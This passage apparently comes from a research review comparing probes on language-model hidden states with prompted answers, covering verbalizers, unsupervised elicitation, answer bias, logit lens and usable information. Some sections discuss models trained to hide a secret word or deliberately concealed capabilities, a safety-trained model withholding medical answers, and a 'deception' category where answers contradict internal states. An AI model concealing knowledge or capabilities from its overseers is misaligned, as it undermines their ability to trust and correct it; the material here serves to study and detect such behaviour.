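For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe is 2.4 points more accurate than the strongest baseline across all questions and 3.0 points more accurate on those from before the training cut-off, but 2.5 points less accurate on obscure facts. Accuracy varies by 3 to 6 points between test folds. The comparison also slightly favours the probe, because its score is the best of 29 layers and the baseline's is the best of four.

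The same study gives a very different result for another small model on two larger sets of trivia questions. The table shows how many points of accuracy the hidden states add to the strongest baseline, on samples where half the answers are correct.

| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.8 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 | 21.3 |

Llama often declines to answer, and refusals may be easy for a probe to predict, but the gains are still 20.8 and 17.7 points without them. Size doesn't explain the difference either, since the larger Qwen model gains little more than the smaller one. The study suggests the cause is a stage in Llama 3's training that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. The study doesn't test this by changing that stage alone.

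How much hidden states add to the text depends on the model and the questions. They add almost nothing for Qwen3-1.7B on the first set of questions but substantially more for Llama on trivia, so testing only one of these pairings would be misleading. These results don't measure an elicitation gap, because the study doesn't prompt the models to judge whether their answers are likely to be right. It does measure Qwen3-1.7B's confidence in its answers, using the log-probability of the chosen tokens and the entropy, or spread, of the next-token probabilities. The average log-probability was about −0.10 for correct answers and −0.15 for incorrect ones, with heavy overlap.

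### Describing hidden states in words

Some methods interpret hidden states with a second language model instead of a probe. They insert the target model's hidden states into this second model, called a verbalizer, which answers questions about them in ordinary language. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines two such methods. It defines privileged information as what one can learn from a model's internal states but not from prompting it.

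One method, Patchscopes, inserts the hidden state of a single token into an unmodified verbalizer. The other, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), inserts the hidden states of all the tokens at one layer and fine-tunes the verbalizer to use them. As a baseline, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of the model only the original text and the question. The tasks covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or the company behind a product. These are the average accuracies.

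| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The text-only baseline equals or beats both methods on average. LIT does better on some individual tasks, such as naming an athlete's position, where it scores 0.66 with Llama and the baseline scores 0.59.

Li and colleagues then showed how a verbalizer could succeed without learning anything about the target model beyond its input. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the hidden states at layer 15 and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model. The Llama model's accuracy averaged 0.64 over the six tasks, compared with 0.61 for LIT at the same layer. This fits the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that hidden states almost always identify the prompt. A verbalizer may in effect recover the text and answer from its own knowledge.

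To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained only the target model on their biographies. Both methods then scored zero on every attribute. In a larger version of the experiment, each attribute had at most ten possible answers, and the researchers trained the verbalizer on the biographies too. LIT averaged 0.24, but it averaged 0.27 when the hidden states came from a target model that had never seen the biographies. The answers must have come from the verbalizer when the target model hadn't seen the biographies, and probably did when it had.

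A linear probe starts with no knowledge of the world, so it can't fail in quite this way. In the larger experiment, a probe on the trained target's hidden states averaged 0.25 on people who were not in the probe's training data. It is hard to tell how much of that reflects the target's knowledge without a score for always guessing the most common answer. The text-only baseline also matters for probes, because if a prompted model answers equally well from the text, a high score from hidden states is no evidence of information that prompting misses.

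### Prompts and probes without trusted labels

Labels are hard to obtain for questions people can't answer reliably. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) compared prompts and probes that receive unlabelled examples of the task. They used the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which have had no assistant training.

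Their main prompting method is bootstrapped few-shot prompting. The model labels some examples, which then go into the prompt when it labels others. After several rounds, the last set of labelled examples serves as the solved examples for the test. One of the unsupervised probes is by Burns and colleagues, and another uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which a statement and its opposite differ most. The probes still benefit from some labels, because the researchers used AUC to decide which end of each direction means "true", and chose the layer where the Burns probe worked best on maths problems.

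The first challenge was a distracting feature. Each maths problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the researchers added text in which a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

Naturally occurring distractions caused larger problems. On a set of political statements, the target was factual correctness, but the bootstrapped prompts and the individual probes agreed more with whether a statement leaned left or right. Only combinations of many principal-component probes avoided this. On comments from a news site, the target was whether a comment was sexually explicit, but the probes matched the labels for toxicity about as well or better. Only bootstrapped prompting avoided this. Naming the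 desired property in the prompt therefore helped on the news comments but not on the political statements.

Bootstrapped prompts and unsupervised probes also did badly at separating safe from malicious computer commands. Neither had an AUC above 0.75 when 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples were safe. A probe trained with labels on a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 0.87 with the 70B model but only 0.67 with the 8B. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers' summary of this work, adds that scores on the commands were already low with equal numbers of safe and malicious examples, partly because of distracting features such as length.

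A lack of variety in the training data didn't always harm the unsupervised probes. On the maths problems, they did at least as well when all the training solutions were wrong as when half were, but significantly worse when all were right.

The last test mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, which have no agreed truth value. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and intermediate ones to the politics. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the maths. A share of 50 per cent means that a method is equally confident about both. No method without trusted labels for the task reached 60 per cent, although some had an AUC above 0.8 on the maths alone. Bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying every politically liberal answer as correct, and some unsupervised probes had learned to tell maths from politics.

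Without labels for the task, neither readout was reliably better. Burns and colleagues found a small advantage for their unsupervised probe, but they compared it with answers to single prompts, and their datasets had fewer distractions of this kind.

### When to expect little or no gap

Prompting does well in these comparisons when ordinary words describe the property and the model's use of those words already largely matches the labels. "Violence" and "high-stakes" are easier to put in a question than the conventions of TACIT or the constraints in an engineering sketch. County populations are similar because people often write them down, and Llama recalled them well in text. How researchers read the answers also matters. McKenzie et al. and Tillman and Mossing both compared the probabilities of two replies instead of taking a yes or no.

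The probes that did no better than prompting lacked labelled examples from the same kind of data as the test. The high-stakes probe learned from synthetic messages, and the unsupervised probes had only unlabelled examples. With enough suitable labels, probes outperformed prompting in the high-stakes and GPT-4o studies, though neither study shows how well the prompted model would do after training on the same examples.

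Plain text, by contrast, does as well as hidden states when it is enough to predict the label. The text may indicate how difficult a question is, or the question may be one that any model with similar training could answer. The input-only controls on engineering sketches gave a similar result once the classifier had enough labels. Such a match doesn't show that prompting will also succeed, because a classifier trained on the text can learn patterns that the model's answers don't reflect, as the best text classifier did on TACIT.

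## Why the probe and the prompt diverge

A probe may outscore a prompt because it has learned patterns from its labels, but there are at least six other possible reasons. Some concern the question, and others the model's last layers or its training. Each reason predicts different results and has its own remedy.

### Labels that define the question

A prompt describes the label in words, whereas a probe learns it from examples. If the description is ambiguous, a probe can score higher even when the model can readily report what it represents. In that case, other classifiers trained on the same labels should also beat the prompt, including those that don't use hidden states, and the probe should do badly once the labelling scheme changes.

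*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested 22 models on medical claims, such as that a service benefits a certain group of patients. Each claim has one of four grades, from high to very low, for the strength of the evidence behind it. Linear probes recovered the grade from every model, with a median AUC of 0.718. When asked for the grade, the models did no better than chance, 25 to 27 percentage points below the probes. But the signal the probes used was largely in the wording of the claims and did not transfer to other medical topics or grading schemes.

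How the claims were graded helps explain this. Of the 20,611 graded claims, 19,870 come from one database of clinical trials. Tayebi Arasteh ranked these trials by the database's risk-of-bias score and labelled the top band moderate, the middle band low and the bottom band very low. A claim's correct grade therefore depends on how its trial compares with others in the database, and nobody could tell from a single claim where the boundaries lie. A probe can learn from 14,425 labelled claims which wordings tend to go with which band, but a model can't learn this from a written definition of the four grades.

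Labels also account for most of the gap on the TACIT queries, but they can't explain every gap. In bargaining, Gemma's hidden states did better than p(accept) when both used the same labels. For economic statistics, hidden states beat Llama's written answers without any true labels for the target variable.

### A bias toward one answer

A model may favour one word whatever the question. Its preference for "yes" over "no" on question x is then

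z_yes − z_no = d(x) + c,

where d(x) depends on the question and c is a constant bias. If c is large, the model gives the same answer to almost everything, even if d(x) separates the two kinds of question well. The AUC of the logits should then be high although many answers are wrong, and a correction for c should recover most of the loss. The logic problems of Villuri and colleagues largely fit this description.

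*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined such disagreements in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. It compared the model's probabilities for the candidate answers, which it calls a query, with a linear probe on the last layer. The questions came from BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false statements). Each question had two options, and the table shows accuracy in per cent.

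| Questions | Model | Query | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 |

Liu and colleagues then sorted the disagreements by how much probability each method gave to the correct answer. They distinguish three types:

- In confabulation, the query is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
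- In "deception", the query is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. To the question "Is Sting a police officer?", for example, a model gave "yes" a probability of 0.70, while the probe gave that answer only a 0.1 chance of being correct. The researchers use the word because earlier work did, and don't claim that the model intends to deceive.
- In heterogeneity, one method is confidently right where the other is unsure, so each does better on different questions.

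Confident contradictions were rare on BoolQ and SciQ, where the query alone was right nearly as often as the probe alone. Only CREAK had a significant number of "deception" cases, and it also had many cases in which the query was right and the probe was wrong.

Liu and colleagues attribute most of the probes' success to better calibration, meaning that answers given a 70 per cent probability are right about 70 per cent of the time. But poor calibration doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. A model that is 99 per cent sure of answers that are right 70 per cent of the time is overconfident but picks the same answers as a well-calibrated model would. Its accuracy suffers only if the threshold between the two answers is in the wrong place. The queries' accuracy on CREAK is close to chance, and an AUC would show whether their probabilities even so ranked true statements above false ones. Liu and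 colleagues used one prompt template per experiment and thought better ones probably existed, especially for CREAK.

A weighted average of the two methods' probabilities did better than the probe alone in four of the six cases. For GPT-J on SciQ, accuracy rose from 88.6 to 90.5 per cent, so the answers contained information the probe had missed. Tillman and Mossing found no benefit from averaging with GPT-4o, but their probes used the hidden state from which the model gives its answer.

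Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction for this kind of bias in 2021. It estimates the bias from dummy prompts without a real question, then divides it out:

corrected score(a) = p(a | question) / p(a | dummy prompt).

Content-free calibration, which raised the scores of all eight models on engineering sketches, corrects a preference for certain answers. (Liu and colleagues use "calibration" in a different sense.) *InnerThoughts* (Chételat, Cotnareanu and colleagues, 2025) tried it with Llama 3 70B on six sets of multiple-choice questions, and it lowered accuracy on all of them, by 0.3 to 1.7 points. Even a logistic regression on the answer logits, trained on thousands of labelled questions, improved accuracy by no more than 1.4 points. Bias can be a large problem when the answers are words like "Tangent" and "Concentric", but it seems to be small when a large model chooses between the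 letters A to D.

### Estimates squeezed into words and digits

A hidden state can represent fine differences that a word or a rounded number can't express. If the output format is the problem, replacing the single answer with an average over all possible answers should shrink the gap. The average weights each value v by the probability that the model gives it:

estimate = Σ v · p(v).

On a scale with four grades this takes one forward pass. For longer numbers, the researcher can average many sampled answers instead.

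Rounding alone should do little damage to a ranking. If an estimate follows a bell curve and is cut into four equally common grades, the grades still correlate with the original at about 0.93. The damage is much greater when nearly every answer falls on the same value, as with some of the statistics Llama wrote for regions. On the clinical claims, the stated grades were no better than chance, so rounding can't be the main cause there unless the models gave most claims the same grade, which would again be a bias toward one answer.

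The number a model writes seems to leave out useful information, since probes have predicted the mean and median of the model's possible answers before it wrote a digit. It is unknown how much averaging a model's answers would narrow the gap between probe and prompt on county statistics.

### Information that the last layers leave unused

Middle layers may compute useful information that never affects the answer. Later layers could overwrite this information, in which case probes should get worse in those layers. Or the information could survive to the last layer in directions that barely affect the answer logits. A probe on the last layer should then do nearly as well as one on a middle layer, and both should do better than the model's own answer.

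Two tools show what a model would answer if it stopped early. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and its unembedding matrix U to the hidden state h at layer ℓ:

logits = Uᵀ · norm(h_ℓ).

Middle layers don't necessarily use the same coordinates as the last one, so the logit lens can show nonsense even where the layer contains the answer. The tuned lens adds a linear correction for each layer,

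logits = Uᵀ · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ),

and fits A_ℓ and b_ℓ so that the result matches the model's final probabilities. Neither tool needs labels for the task. If later layers spoil a good answer, accuracy through the lens should peak below the top of the model.

Chételat and colleagues applied the logit lens to all 80 layers of Llama 3 70B. On each of their six sets of questions, accuracy was low until layer 35, where it jumped close to its final level. So the model settles on its answer less than halfway through its layers, and there is no sign that later layers discard a much better one. However, the logit lens detects only information that points toward an answer word, so it can miss what a probe would find.

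The researchers also trained a small neural network on the hidden states of all the layers at the last token. The other rows of the table show the accuracy, in per cent, of predictors with less access to the model, trained on the same labels. Where the researchers tried both logistic regression and a neural network, the table gives the higher accuracy. The last row is for LoRA fine-tuning of a compressed copy of the model.

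| Predictor | AQuA | HellaSwag | LogiQA | CosmosQA | MedMCQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 36.5 | 82.2 | 64.3 | 78.4 | 83.6 | 73.9 |
| Trained on answer logits | 37.1 | 83.6 | 64.5 | 79.7 | 83.8 | 73.8 |
| Trained on last layer | 44.1 | 85.1 | 65.0 | 79.9 | 83.9 | 73.7 |
| Trained on all layers | 47.2 | 87.2 | 66.6 | 80.3 | 84.0 | 74.1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 48.5 | 95.5 | 69.3 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 75.0 |

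The largest gain, 10.8 points, is on AQuA, a set of algebra questions. Correcting the logits accounts for 0.6 points of it, using the last layer's hidden state adds 7.0, and using the remaining layers adds 3.1. So most of the useful information is still present in the last layer, but the unembedding matrix doesn't extract it. The result is similar for economic statistics, where probes did about equally well at every layer Buckmann and colleagues tried except the earliest.

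The AQuA result needs some caution because its test questions come from a random split of the original training set. If that set contains near-copies of some questions, the network could have learned their answers from the labels. Logistic regression on the last layer did better than the direct answer on AQuA but worse on the other five datasets, as one would expect if AQuA had unusually many near-copies.

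Chételat and colleagues also argue that the last layer can't hold everything. Each of the 80 layers has 64 attention heads that each contribute 128 numbers, for a total of 655,360, but a hidden state has only 8,192. This makes some overwriting likely, but it doesn't show that anything useful is lost, because many of the contributions may be redundant.

The gains were largest where the model was least confident in its answers. Chételat and colleagues measured confidence as the difference between the probabilities of the two options the model rated most probable. Ranking the six sets from lowest to highest average confidence gives nearly the same order as ranking them from largest to smallest gain, with only MedMCQA and MMLU swapped. Room for improvement doesn't fully explain this pattern, because direct answers to MMLU are wrong 26 per cent of the time, but the network gains only 0.2 points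 there.

If the hidden states contain evidence for the right answer that reaches the output only weakly, we would expect the model to have low confidence in its answer. Low confidence fits less well with a model that firmly gives one answer while its hidden states firmly indicate another. However, the comparison covers only six datasets, and it doesn't show whether the unsure answers within each dataset are the ones that the network corrects.

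### Too little computation before the answer

A model that answers directly has one pass through a fixed number of layers. If it writes out its reasoning first, it can use each step as input to the next, which gives it far more computation. Writing out the reasoning should therefore help most with problems that take several steps.

The results in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* mostly fit this prediction. Averaged over 25 tasks, written reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 46 to 69 per cent and that of Qwen 2.5 7B from 52 to 77. Llama's accuracy on the GSM8K school maths problems rose from 9 to 85 per cent, but it rose only from 64 to 75 on a set of commonsense questions and fell from 63 to 53 on film recommendations.

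A lack of computation explains why direct answers are poor, but not why a probe would do better. A probe on the last token of the prompt can use only what the same forward pass computed, and a probe on a middle layer can use only part of that. Too little computation can create a gap only if the pass computes most of the solution but has too few layers left to turn it into the right word, or if the probe uses a shortcut, as it could with the optimisation problems.

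The same paper tested whether states from the model's reasoning could improve its direct answers:

1. The researchers let the model reason in writing and saved the hidden states of every token it wrote, in three late layers.
2. They copied each state into a second run, at the last token of a prompt that asked for the answer only.
3. If that run then gave the correct answer, they called the state "recovering". This happened for 17 per cent of Llama's states and 28 per cent of Qwen's.
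4. For each question, they averaged the recovering states into c⁺ and the others into c⁻, and computed the direction c⁺ − 0.5c⁻.
5. They turned the direct prompt's last hidden state to point along this direction, without changing its length, and let the model answer.

Accuracy rose to 85 per cent for Llama and 86 per cent for Qwen, higher than with written reasoning, and the models wrote about 19 tokens on average instead of 197 and 245. The paper concludes that for most questions the direct prompt's representation space contains a direction that leads to the right answer.

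That is true, but the researchers used the correct answer to find the direction. On a true-or-false question whose answer is "true", any state that makes the model say "true" counts as recovering, so the average of such states may encode only the word "true". Turning the hidden state the opposite way, toward c⁻, supports this reading, because it lowered accuracy to 9 per cent for Llama and 16 per cent for Qwen, well below chance on these tasks, many of which have only two options.

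If the direct prompt's state already pointed to the solution, the researchers should have been able to find the direction without the correct answer. They trained a regression to predict the direction from the direct prompt, but it gave no improvement. Using a single direction for each task, averaged over its questions, didn't help either. So the experiment shows that states from written reasoning contain results that can change a direct answer, but it doesn't show that the model had those results before it reasoned. On arithmetic, the redirected models also wrote out short intermediate steps, so they were still computing as they wrote.

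### Training that changes what a model says

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it toward replies that people approve of. For a common form of this training, the ideal result is

p*(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β),

where p₀ is the base model's probability for reply x, r is the reward for that reply, and β controls how far the model may move from the base version. For a choice between accepting and rejecting, the log-odds become

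log[p*(accept)/p*(reject)] = log[p₀(accept)/p₀(reject)] + [r(accept) − r(reject)]/β.

If the last term is the same for every offer, training has only added a constant bias. The model still ranks the offers in the same order, and a new threshold can undo the change. But if people approve of accepting fair offers and rejecting unfair ones, the term varies with the offer. The probabilities then move from what players do toward what people think players should do.

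Shapira and colleagues found that base models predicted human players' decisions in repeated games better than assistant versions did. The prompt format did not explain the difference. When both versions received the same plain text, the base models won five times as many comparisons as the assistant versions, and they did about as well when both received the assistant's chat format. Across ten wordings of the bargaining and negotiation prompts, including one that asked what a human would do, the base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons.

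The assistant version predicted better in 57 of 71 pairs for games played only once, and in 62 of 90 for choices between lotteries. Human choices in the one-shot games are fairly close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy, and the assistants' probabilities were closer to it than the base models'. The assistants' better predictions in these games would be hard to explain if training had only added a constant bias or made the models worse at prediction in general.

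The study compares only answer-token probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the assistant versions' hidden states still contain what their answers have lost. Fitting the same kind of probe to both versions of a model would test this. If post-training changes only the model's answers, the two probes should score alike and the gap should be larger for the assistant version. Post-training can't be the only cause of gaps, however, because Gemma-2-2B has one in bargaining and appears to be a base model.

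Training can also make a model refuse to answer. *Probing Hidden States for Calibrated, Alignment-Resistant Predictions in LLMs* includes a model that had been safety-trained to withhold medical information. Its written answers to MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical questions, were never correct. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the model was presumably refusing to choose. Probes on its hidden states recovered 87 per cent of the performance it had lost.

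Labels may explain some of that recovery, although they seem to help little on this dataset. With about 128,000 labelled questions from MedMCQA, the network of Chételat and colleagues improved Llama 3 70B by only 0.4 points. A weaker model might benefit more from them. The answers may also be recoverable without a probe, because a model that refuses in text still assigns a probability to each of the four letters.

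### Training to withhold a fact

The clearest way to study withholding is to train a model to keep a secret that the experimenter knows. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about one secret word, such as "flame", without ever saying it. They asked each model for a hint and took the hidden state just before it started to reply. They compared three ways of guessing the word from this state:

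- An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about hidden states, scored 80 per cent.
- HARP, their own method, scored 73 per cent. It stores 26 million hidden states from ordinary documents together with the surrounding text. An AI agent looks up the stored states closest to the new one and infers the word from what their texts have in common.
- A sparse autoencoder, with a language model to interpret its active features, scored 51 per cent.

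A request for a hint doesn't contain the secret word, so the methods can't have recovered it from the input and must be drawing on what the model learned in training. Verbalizers, by contrast, could recover facts about countries and products from the input. The scores are somewhat generous, because a related word such as "fire" for "flame" also counts as correct.

Balasubramanian and Feizi compare the methods with each other but not with prompting, so these scores don't measure an elicitation gap. A useful baseline would be a second language model that reads the hints and guesses the word. Training a model on a single secret may leave an unusually clear trace in its hidden states. If ordinary training taught a model to conceal a fact, that fact could be harder to find.

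*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) recommends fine-tuning over prompting or activation steering for eliciting capabilities that researchers have deliberately hidden in a model. In the most resistant model, prompting revealed the hidden capability on multiple-choice questions but not on a coding task. Activation steering failed even on multiple-choice questions.

Withholding is an unlikely explanation for the gap in models that haven't been trained to do it. If a model were withholding what it knew, its answers would be confidently wrong while probes were confidently right, and Liu and colleagues rarely found that combination outside the CREAK dataset.

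### Which explanations can hold together

| Explanation | Prediction | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels define the question | A classifier trained on the input alone also beats the prompt | Give the model the same labelled examples |
| Bias toward one answer | The logits rank cases well, but many answers are wrong | Correct the bias or move the threshold |
| Words and digits are too coarse | An average over possible answers beats the single written one | Use probabilities or many samples |
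| The last layers leave information unused | With the same labels, hidden states beat answer logits | Train a probe or fine-tune the model |
| Too little computation | Reasoning helps most on problems with several steps | Let the model reason first |
| Post-training changes the answers | The base version's answers are closer to the probe's | Use the base version or a probe |
| Training to withhold | Hidden states reveal a fact that the model's replies conceal | Fine-tune the model, or read its hidden states |

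Most of these explanations can apply to the same model at once. A probe can learn the labelling convention and correct a bias in the same fit, so the benefit of labels is hard to separate from the other explanations. Post-training may cause the bias, and training a model to withhold answers is a deliberate form of post-training.

Unused information and too little computation are harder to combine as explanations, because for a given question the forward pass has either worked out the answer or it hasn't. Both can still apply to different questions in the same dataset. On AQuA, the network trained on all layers answered about 11 per cent more of the questions correctly than the model did, which suggests that the forward pass had computed useful information that the model's answers didn't reflect. The network still got 53 per cent wrong, and for many of those questions the model probably needed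 more steps.

In bargaining, most other explanations for the gap can be ruled out. Both readouts of Gemma had the same labels and came from the same forward pass, so neither labels nor computation can explain the difference. Constant bias in p(accept) can't explain it either, because TabPFN could correct it. Nor can rounding the answer to a word, because p(accept) is a graded score. If Gemma-2-2B is a base model, post-training played no part. The remaining explanation is that the hidden states contain information that a preference between two words doesn't capture.

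## How to compare a probe with a prompt fairly

Shapira and colleagues could rule out many explanations in their bargaining comparison because they changed only the readout. In most other studies, the probe and the prompt also differ in labels, inputs or tuning effort, so the gap combines several effects. Separating these effects requires a definition of what hidden states add to an answer and an experiment that changes one thing at a time.

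### The mutual-information objection

A hidden state has no more mutual information with the label than the prompt does, so the gap can't be defined as extra information about the label in the hidden state. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* uses the same fact to object to probing in general. The paper concludes that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of the mutual information, and that a perfect probe would reveal something about language and nothing about the representation.

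The paper's own experiments show why this is incomplete. They compare BERT's hidden states with fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. BERT's vector identifies the word, so its mutual information with the word's part of speech can't be lower than fastText's. Yet for Turkish, probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech when they used BERT's vectors and 0.23 when they used fastText's, and BERT did no better than fastText in six of 11 languages. The paper attributes this to training probes on limited data. It calls for a rigorous measure of how easily a probe can extract information, but doesn't propose one.

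### Usable information

A footnote in the same paper mentions a possible exception, which is now the standard answer to the objection. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) measure how much a representation helps a predictor with limited abilities.

They start by choosing a predictive family V, which is the set of predictors one is allowed to use, such as all linear probes. Each predictor f receives a representation r and gives a probability to every possible label. Its log loss on one case is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label, so a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit and a probability of 0.25 costs 2. The best average log loss in the family is

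H_V(Y | R) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[r](y).

H_V(Y) is the best average log loss without any input. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R).

The family must include predictors that ignore their input, so that seeing the representation can't make the best log loss worse.

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information and the objection applies again. With a smaller family, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with its topic as the decrypted text, but a program that classifies ordinary English can use only the decrypted version. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) adds the example of a code that assigns each sentence its own whole number. The number has as much mutual information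 with any label as BERT's hidden states do, but a linear probe could use very little of that information. A language model's layers can thus make the information in a prompt more usable by a linear probe without adding to it.

Usable information is closely related to R-squared, the score earlier sections used for numerical targets. If the family consists of linear predictions with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, usable information is R-squared multiplied by the variance of the label.

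This answer to the objection makes the result depend on the family of predictors, V. On the engineering sketches of Liang and colleagues, for example, the hidden states contain much more usable information than the raw numbers if V is linear, but only a little more than boosted trees can get from those numbers. Researchers have to choose V for a reason outside the experiment, such as what a practical monitor could run.

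The theory also gives a reason to expect a positive gap. A trained probe on Gemma's final hidden state could copy the weights that produce p(accept), and enlarging a family can't raise its best log loss, a property that Xu and colleagues call monotonicity. With unlimited labels, then, the best probe on that state can't have a higher log loss than the model's own choice between the two words. The size of a positive gap therefore matters more than its existence. A negative gap can arise when labels are few, when the test data differ from the training data, or when the two readouts have different inputs.

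### What hidden states add to an answer

Subtracting the prompted answer's score from the hidden states' score can miss what the hidden states add. Hewitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it ambiguous. Most words aren't ambiguous, so a probe on this representation would do worse than a probe on the words alone. Subtraction would therefore give a negative number, even though the representation contains the information that the words lack.

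Their solution is to give the baseline B to both probes:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R).

This is conditional usable information. Researchers measure it by training one probe on B joined to the hidden states and another on B joined to a vector of zeros, then taking the difference between their scores. In ELMo, an early language model, the first layer above the input scored 0.20 bits for predicting parts of speech and the next layer scored 0.16 when the layers were scored separately. When both probes also included the input vectors, the scores were 0.22 and 0.20, so the gap fell from 0.04 bits to 0.02. Part of the apparent loss between layers was therefore information already in the input.

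For an elicitation gap, B should contain the model's answer and anything else the user already has. In this example with invented numbers, a predictor estimates how likely Alice, a seller, is to accept an offer, and sellers accept half of all offers. The table gives the predictor's log loss on new decisions.

| What the predictor receives | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 |
| p(accept) | 0.93 |
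| Hidden states | 0.78 |
| Game features | 0.80 |
| Game features and p(accept) | 0.72 |
| Game features and hidden states | 0.68 |
| Game features, p(accept) and hidden states | 0.67 |

Used alone, the hidden states give a log loss 0.15 bits lower than p(accept) does, but some of that lead comes from facts such as the price and the deadline, which the user already has as game features. Adding the hidden states to the game features lowers the log loss by 0.12 bits, from 0.80 to 0.68. Adding p(accept) instead lowers it by 0.08, to 0.72, so most of the improvement is available from the answer too. Adding the hidden states to the game features and p(accept) together lowers the log loss from 0.72 to 0.67. Only this last drop measures what the answer leaves out. It is 0.05 bits per decision, a third of the gap between the two readouts used alone.

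That figure still depends on the prompt. A better prompt might lower 0.72 to 0.67 on its own, and the hidden states would then add nothing.

The average can also hide large differences between cases. Suppose Alice accepts an offer, and adding the hidden states lowers her predicted probability of accepting from 0.8 to 0.6. The usable information they add for this decision is log₂(0.6/0.8) = −0.42 bits. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that usable information can be negative in a single case, even though the average for the best predictor can't be. Sorting the cases by usable information would show which offers the model's answer fails on.

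Shapira and colleagues ran the nested comparison for Gemma, scored by AUC instead of log loss. Adding the hidden states to game features and p(accept) raises the AUC by 2.4 points in bargaining, about two standard errors of an unpaired difference, and by 0.4 points in negotiation. This is the strictest measure of what Gemma's answer leaves out, and there is some doubt about whether the small gain in bargaining differs from zero.

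### A good ranking with a bad threshold

A prompted score may contain almost everything a user needs and still give poor answers. In another invented example, a model gives these values of p(accept) to ten offers:

- five that the seller accepted: 0.46, 0.41, 0.38, 0.33, 0.24
- five that the seller rejected: 0.29, 0.19, 0.15, 0.11, 0.06

In 24 of the 25 pairs of an accepted and a rejected offer, the accepted one has the higher score, so the AUC is 24/25 = 0.96. In the remaining pair, the accepted offer scores 0.24 and the rejected one 0.29. But every score is below 0.5, so the model's written answer is always "reject", which gives an accuracy of 50 per cent and a macro-F1 of 0.33.

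Now suppose the researcher has four other labelled offers. The model gave the two accepted ones 0.44 and 0.35, and the two rejected ones 0.25 and 0.12. A threshold of 0.30, halfway between 0.25 and 0.35, separates the accepted offers from the rejected ones. With this threshold, the model is right on nine of the ten test offers, and macro-F1 rises to 0.90.

A probe with an accuracy of 80 per cent would have scored 30 points above the model's written answers, but it scores 10 points below them once four labels are used to correct them. Training sets the probe's threshold through the constant b, so comparing the probe with uncorrected answers gives it an advantage that has little to do with hidden states. Reporting the AUC along with accuracy would reveal this advantage. For more than two classes, the equivalent correction is to train a small classifier on the answer probabilities.

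### The same model, input and test cases

The probe and the prompt should use the same model. Otherwise the gap also includes the difference between two models, as in the comparison of Gemini's answers with the hidden states of much smaller Observers.

They should also come from the same input, and preferably the same token, as in Tillman and Mossing's prompted probes. When the inputs differ, as in the study by Choo and colleagues, a worse answer may mean either that the model failed to compute the label or that it computed the label but failed to write it.

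The probe and the prompt also have to be tested on the same cases, including those where the model refuses or writes something unusable. Dropping these cases for only one method would make that method look better. Buckmann and colleagues dropped implausible estimates from both, which is fair, although the remaining score no longer describes how the model does on every county. A study might report the score on the cases both methods share and the percentage of all cases with a usable answer.

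### Equal labels, shown as a curve

Giving a probe and a prompt the same number of labels keeps researchers from mistaking the value of the labels for the value of the hidden states. But no single number is right. Few-shot prompting tends to do better with very few labels and probes with more, so a researcher could make either method look better by choosing the number.

Researchers can avoid this problem by plotting each method's score at several label budgets, such as 0, 4, 16, 64 and 256 labels. The graph should also include an input-only classifier, to show how well the task can be learned from the labels without a language model. Labels used to choose a prompt, a threshold or a layer also count towards the budget.

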